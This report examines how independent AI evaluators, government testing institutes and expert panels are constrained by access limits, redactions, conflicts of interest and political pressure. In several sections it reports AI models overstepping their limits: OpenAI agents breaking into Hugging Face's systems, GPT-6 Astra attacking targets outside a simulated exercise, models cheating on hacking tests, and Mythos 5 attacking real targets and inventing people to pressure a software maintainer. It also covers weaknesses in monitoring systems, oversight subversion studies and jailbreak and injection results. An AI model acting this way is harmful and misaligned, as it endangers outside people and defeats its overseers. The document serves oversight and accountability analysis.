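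Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. While OpenAI was still developing its agents, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so a test just before release could not have caught the problem. Such a test also can't prevent harm a model has already done inside the company. And the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by querying them.

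For METR's Frontier Risk Report, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the two groups found weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. METR also briefly investigated how the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved, reasoned and worked together.

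### The promises of September 2026

The Hugging Face incident made embedded evaluation a public issue. In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also said they supported embedding outsiders.

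Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, a signatory, describes as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Altman's promise was more demanding, because a company can work with an evaluator without letting it see much.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five minimum conditions:

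- evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest;
- each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints;
- evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board;
- the company can't retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding if they report them;
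- evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

The letter accepts some redactions, but only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

### What the evaluators got

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that they have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

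A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
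- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work.

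The table compares two of OpenAI's pilots with a study that METR began at Anthropic in August, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Speed of AI research | Models that subvert oversight | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
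| Redaction right | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Right to describe limits | Can disclose redactions and whether findings depend on them | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can report refused requests and restrictions that mattered |

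METR and Transluce took no payment for this work, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include cooling-off periods, which typically require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it assessed.

OpenAI's pilot does not provide the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

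OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's commitment under the Accord and involves credible evaluators, but he sees signs that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge.

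The pilot meets some of the Forum's conditions. OpenAI chose several evaluators with different skills. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and can take disputes to it directly. Anthropic comes much closer on access, but its right to remove any non-public information from METR's study is broader than the letter's exceptions.

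### How limited access can affect a finding

Restrictions on access can change an evaluator's conclusions even if nobody hides anything. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. Suppose a hypothetical company has 40 alignment tests, eight of which have serious flaws. An evaluator who reviews ten tests chosen at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one flawed test. If the company picks the ten tests it considers best, the evaluator may see no flaws and truthfully report that everything it reviewed was good. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which should help readers notice when limited access may have affected its conclusions.

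Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The public report will therefore leave out the models that embedded evaluators are especially well placed to reach. The board committee will see those results, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some check is sensible, since employees can be wrong. But when Apollo can't establish a claim itself, publication depends on OpenAI, which the claim might embarrass. If an employee said that a monitoring system had been off for a month, and Apollo couldn't see the records, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and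 how this limited its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" to mean the right to describe limits on an evaluator's access. Apollo considers this right an essential part of the pilot and has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Admitting this uncertainty is much better than giving false reassurance, but it leaves those questions unanswered.

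### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what embedded evaluators can discover, and that they may be able to publish little of it. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and records of how employees used AI. They did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models themselves. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

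Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where graders can easily tell right answers from wrong ones. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
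|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the main result look more precise than it is. Changing the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are can move the result almost anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

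METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but much less sure about AI's share. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it was starting to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

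In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. An evaluator that wanted to alarm people could have led with this figure to make the finding sound much more dramatic. METR treated it as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

The study appeared on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A doubling in research speed could attract investors as easily as it could worry safety researchers, so the result doesn't show whom METR wanted to please, if anyone.

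### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The published benchmark results are consistent with both almost no speed-up and a near tripling. METR's judgement that the pace had roughly doubled therefore depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but the redactions prevent most outside experts from examining it.

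Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they were commercially necessary and repeated Anthropic's argument that disclosure could speed up other companies. That is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast. METR reported the argument without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

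Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the study. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Whatever the reason, an evaluator can't promise the public an answer to a question if the company being evaluated can cancel it. Readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it.

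### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, dates from December 2025 and sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The company that built the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including staff who currently work for the company or its direct competitors, and shares in the evaluator owned by a competitor. Evaluators record their answers in a checklist, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report and as Transluce plans to do for its OpenAI pilot.

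Evaluators helped write the AEF-1 standard. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Kalkar and colleagues list Conrad Stosz (now at Transluce), Charles Foster (now at METR) and Samira Nedungadi (now at SecureBio) as co-authors of AEF-1. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but also have an interest in a standard that their own organisations can meet.

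Outsiders often can't tell whether a project meets the AEF-1 standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied it to twelve projects, mostly by reading public documents. The contracts were secret, so its researchers had to judge access and independence from outward signs.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. It asks about current jobs but not recent ones. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had left OpenAI for METR the year before, but the report's checklist did not mention this. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI and later helped write a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. Former insiders can be useful evaluators because they know where problems are likely to be, but disclosure forms should still list their previous jobs.

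The standard doesn't cover pending job offers either. The METR evaluator who had been discussing a job with Anthropic eventually declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. METR handled this fairly well, although a stricter rule would have removed the evaluator from the study during the talks.

An evaluator's ties to a competitor of the company it assesses could make its report too harsh. AEF-1 bars control by the company under assessment, but doesn't expressly bar control by a rival. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still owns the shares. If it still owns them, Goodfire has a shareholder that could gain from bad news about OpenAI. Goodfire may also have a reason to be lenient, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying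 it for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire rejected. By comparison, two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competitor discuss the recommendations those ties affect, but not vote on them.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap in the rules on family ties with an invented brother and sister who found an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an organisation, funded by their father's charity, that evaluates the company. While he is evaluating it, she offers him a well-paid job. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts, although its general duty to disclose conflicts might. The example is extreme, but a few extra questions about relatives and their jobs would cover much of it.

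Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Another question on the checklist could fix that, but a checklist can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Transluce expects to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access that it has yet to finalise with OpenAI. It will therefore be judging OpenAI's tests while hoping for better terms from the company. A law guaranteeing access would reduce this pressure more than a disclosure form could.

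### Ties between companies, donors and evaluators

Bak-Coleman describes a wider pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI, directed AI grants at a charity linked to effective altruism and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

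The comparison with a charity funded by oil investors works well for money and jobs but less well for effective altruism. Such a charity would be unlikely to exaggerate the dangers of oil, whereas effective altruism might push evaluators towards alarm. The movement could also lead evaluators to study loss of control closely and neglect more ordinary harms. The Forum calls for a range of viewpoints to prevent this, but hosting several evaluators helps less if they share donors, former employers and assumptions.

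METR's conflict policy uses a stricter test than AEF-1's checklist. Staff must ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Bak-Coleman thinks many of the Forum's members would fail that test. Bak-Coleman's argument is mostly about public trust, and it includes no example of an evaluator changing a finding to please a company or donor.

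METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, but this answers only part of the criticism, since its staff may still hope for future access or a job. The other usual defence is that the field is small. This explains why former colleagues keep evaluating one another, and banning everyone with a past tie might leave too few people who understand the systems. But a shortage of experts doesn't make them more impartial, and specialists from other fields could at least check their reasoning.

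The evaluators' best defence is that they disclose a lot about their limits. Without METR's disclosures, critics would know much less about the job talks, the redactions and the cancelled check. Readers may still adjust too little for what they learn from disclosures, as the guessers did in the coin-jar experiment.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't clearly favour either side. METR accepted the company's low ratings, which an evaluator that wanted to raise alarm would have resisted. It also criticised the February report's evidence and the warning threshold, and an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have been gentler about both. The reviews can't prove that METR is unbiased, though, because an evaluator that wanted to keep both its access and its reputation among safety researchers might have done the same.

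Cotra argues for making the evidence itself public, which would let outsiders judge METR's reasoning without judging its motives. Outsiders can't do that for most of the key evidence in the Anthropic study.

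## Can government institutes and expert panels resist political pressure?

A government could pass a law requiring AI companies to give its testers access, and could pay those testers enough that they never had to please a client. Britain and the United States have set up testing institutes without passing such a law. Both institutes are part of ministries, so they depend on politicians as well as on companies.

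### Two institutes without a law behind them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. Its American equivalent is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name follows President Donald Trump's order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", which is the subject of *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026). This section calls the American body "the US centre" for simplicity.

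| | AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Head | An official of the ministry | Chosen by the Commerce Department; post vacant in November 2026 |
| Money | £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing | About $10 million in 2026 |
| Power to compel access | None | None of its own |
| Publication | Frequent, but no law guarantees it | Largely limited to Chinese models and guidance since mid-2026 |

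The budget figures come from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British figure seems to be a total, while the American one covers a single year, so the gap is smaller than it looks, though still large.

The US centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall before he had finished the hiring paperwork. The department told Mitchell only that it had decided to go in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

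A recent job at Anthropic is a real conflict of interest for someone who will judge Anthropic's models. But a conflict-of-interest rule would also have covered Burns's time at OpenAI, and the *Post*'s explanation, as MeriTalk relays it, mentions only Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director took over temporarily.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help run the centre. By November the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff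 at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In June, a US House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A president could still choose a loyal director, but the law could make it harder to rename, move or empty the centre without a vote in Congress.

### What the new names changed

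When the British institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, ministers presented the change as a focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name, since AISI has gone on to publish studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI models persuade people and how much AI helps people at work, none of which is strictly a security question.

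The US government took a sharper tone when it renamed its institute. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw mostly continuity and welcomed that the institute had kept its core mission under a new name.

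According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still tests models for national security risks but concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus is a sensible guard against speculation, but it also means that a danger nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a model that hides its intentions, may get attention only after it has caused harm.

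The same remit requires the centre to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to help secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give the centre a reason to find American models safe and Chinese models dangerous, whoever runs it.

### Testing before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Its voluntary framework lets the government see top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned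 on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In July the White House began deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in CNBC's story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government does not approve companies' releases. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the agencies test for or what result would hold a model back.

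Under this arrangement, the White House officials who now direct the centre's staff belong to the same administration that decides whether to restrict models. A tester who knows that the White House wants a model held back, or wants it on sale before a Chinese rival, also knows which finding would support that goal.

The public sees little of the testers' work on American models. On 26 June a senator asked Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). ABC News later reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too strong, because NIST has since released draft guidance and assessments of Chinese models, including one in August. None of those releases assesses an American model.

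Publishing only some assessments can mislead readers even if each one is accurate. Suppose the centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds serious flaws in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. Readers will learn of four flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. Some results may be too useful to attackers to publish, but AISI publishes findings about American models, so withholding all such findings can't be the only safe choice.

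### Seventeen days in September

AISI has to ask companies for early access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could change this. For three years, the companies mostly agreed. In the spring of 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

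On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the official reason was to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. An unnamed official added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

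Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, explaining that only some American organisations could use it and that it was working with the government to widen access. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

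The White House backed down on 11 October, 17 days after the story broke. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the change as a softer stance on international safety work.

The American reason for the delay was understandable. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, and a government will want to fix its own first. No public evidence suggests that the White House was punishing AISI for its findings. But many outside evaluators get less than 17 days before a launch, so a delay that long can push their testing past the release. The delay also showed that the companies' goodwill wasn't enough, because a foreign government could overrule it.

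### Can AISI afford unwelcome findings?

The best test is what AISI published while its access was in doubt. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, AISI released *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI asked the model only to complete a hacking exercise in a fully simulated world. It found that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

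OpenAI doesn't seem to have retaliated. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it had tested OpenAI's newest model with the safeguards against hacking turned off. Ordinary customers can't turn these off, so OpenAI was still giving AISI special access two months after an embarrassing report.

AISI has published other findings that were probably unwelcome to companies. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability.

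These cases are encouraging, but outsiders can't tell whether AISI softened or dropped other findings. OpenAI had also warned about Astra's hacking ability before AISI did, so AISI risked less by publishing its September report. A finding that stopped a launch would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

How much access to models AISI could lose over an unwelcome finding depends on whom the finding offends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI tests 12 models a year, four from each of three companies, and that a harsh report has a 10% chance of losing it one company's models for a year. The expected loss is 0.4 of a test, and any serious finding is worth that. If the report instead annoys a government that can block access to all three companies' models, the same 10% chance gives an expected loss of 1.2 tests. A finding that embarrasses Washington could therefore lead to three times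 the expected loss of one that embarrasses a company.

### When the tester caused the incident

In August 2026 AISI had to assess itself. The *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven AI models, working as agents, tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given them access to the real internet and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

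Some agents had been attacking real targets since 25 July. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI admitted several faults of its own:

- it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models and was too slow to reconsider;
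- nobody was watching the runs with tools built for that purpose;
- in some runs, a badly written task led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise;
- the instructions didn't forbid attacks on outsiders.

That is a fairly full admission, and AISI also said it would ask METR for an outside review. But AISI had a reason to play down its own part in the incident, and its mission gave it a reason to play up the danger of the models. It wrote that the models' behaviour was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but it had uncovered it by accident, through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began.

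The choice of denominator also affects how risky a model looks. AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, and stressed that the overwhelming majority had gone as intended. But Mythos 5 appears to account for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and it took part in only 43 runs, which makes its rate 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for the tenth, out of 35 runs. The 21% figure is the relevant one for judging how Mythos 5 behaves. AISI didn't hide it, since it published the numbers needed to calculate it.

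The companies also had an interest in how the incidents were explained. OpenAI (2026) attributed the incidents at two outside testers to how the testers had set up and controlled their tests, combined with the models' growing abilities. AISI's report gave a similar mixture of causes. In October AISI went further and replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. This weakens the explanation most convenient for Anthropic, that the model had merely mistaken reality for part of the exercise. The finding is convenient for AISI because it moves some of the blame from the test to the model, which is a good reason to want METR's review too.

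### Judging Chinese models

The US centre's evaluations of Chinese models are worth checking for exaggerated threats, because the government that ordered them also wants the world to buy American AI. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the centre to evaluate China's leading models. In September 2025, the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

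The DeepSeek models did worse on almost everything:

- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance.
- When the testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
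- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims.

One of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation is alarming claims about many largely unrelated questions, and this list fits that description. It also fits a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek's models were behind and its safeguards were poor, since the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for emphasis to explain.

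Two features look more political. The test of propaganda counted only one government's claims, so it couldn't show whether American models repeat American ones. And Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", though the centre had tested only three models from one company, and none from France or Korea. The exaggeration was in Lutnick's summary, much as the firmest claims about Iraq were in the paper written for the public.

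The centre's later work was more careful. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it used a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The centre then converted ability to a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies its odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

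The centre concluded from these scores that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
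| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Translating software (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 kept up on the first two tests and fell behind on the other three. The abstract reasoning and software tests use questions that the public can't see. That makes them better evidence in one way, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. But outsiders can't inspect the hidden questions either, and the centre itself built both the software test and the hacking test. (It also estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks.)

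The centre sensibly checked that it was running V4 properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on the science questions. It also chose its set of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked whichever tests made V4 look worst, but it could still have built a set that suits American models.

Britain's AISI provides a partial check. It found that V4 and another open Chinese model matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is smaller than eight months, but it covers only hacking. The two institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July and agreed that it trailed the best American models on hacking. An assessment is harder to bias when it is shared with a partner that has less to gain from American dominance, although Britain is not neutral between Washington and Beijing.

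The centre also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, by up to 53%. Its government can't have wanted to hear that, and an assessor determined to put buyers off Chinese AI would have left it out.

Political pressure on these evaluations pushes in different directions. Officials who want to discourage customers from using Chinese models need those models to look insecure. Officials who want credit for American leadership need them to look less capable, which plays down the danger that a Chinese model could help hackers or terrorists. Officials who want tighter export controls have a reason to make them look more capable.

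### Three expert panels

Expert panels rarely need access to secret models, so nobody can threaten to take it away. Governments influence them mainly by choosing their members and editing their reports.

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of three prominent reports of its kind. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, chaired its interim edition of May 2024, and AISI coordinated the work. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but the writers kept control of the content and set out where experts disagree instead of voting on an answer. The weak point is that AISI is a directorate of one government's ministry, and an organiser can shape a report through deadlines and drafts without changing any of its conclusions.

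The UN's panel has a broader mandate and looser rules. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the Secretary-General recommended its 40 members. Some members come from private companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which didn't specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and report preparation.

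The UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel hadn't explained how it secured or demonstrated its independence. Without that explanation, they argued, the panel is hard to tell apart from the many interest groups in the field. Their criticism is about the panel's safeguards and doesn't show that anyone distorted a finding.

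The European Union's scientific panel has the clearest rule against ties to AI companies. The AI Act, which created the panel, requires the European Commission to choose experts who are independent of every AI provider, and each expert must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand access to the model and fine a company that refuses, which neither AISI nor the US centre can do. But the Commission also decides whether to act on an alert, and the independence rule doesn't address members whose employers or donors gain when AI looks dangerous.

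Two of the panels also share a leader, Bengio. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as co-chair of the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. His LawZero role gives him some interest in people taking AI risk seriously, just as other members' jobs at companies may give them an interest in reassuring people about it. The shared leadership matters more when the two panels agree, because their errors are probably correlated, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

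Governments will want some say over a text that carries their authority. At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a reason to support the result but also lets them bargain over the wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a milder process for AI, in which a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes.

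Recording an objection in a footnote leaves the experts' sentence unchanged and shows readers who objected. But the footnote has to appear in the version that most people read, and the State Department's dissent on Iraq did not.

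## Do people who dissent from an assessment have a safe channel?

An assessment can include an objection in a footnote only if someone is willing to raise it. A dissent channel is a protected way for people who disagree with an assessment to put their disagreement on record or take it to a higher authority. The US government has run several such channels for decades.

### Four established channels

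| Channel | Who must answer | Deadline | Who sees the dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in a National Intelligence Estimate | Nobody | None | Everyone who reads the full estimate |
| Intelligence ombudsman | The ombudsman | None in the law | The ombudsman and whoever receives the findings |
| State Department's Dissent Channel | The department's policy planning staff | Full reply normally within 30 to 60 working days | The secretary of state and a few senior officials |
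| Nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions | A senior manager, after a panel's review | A goal of about four months | The panel and managers, and sometimes the public |

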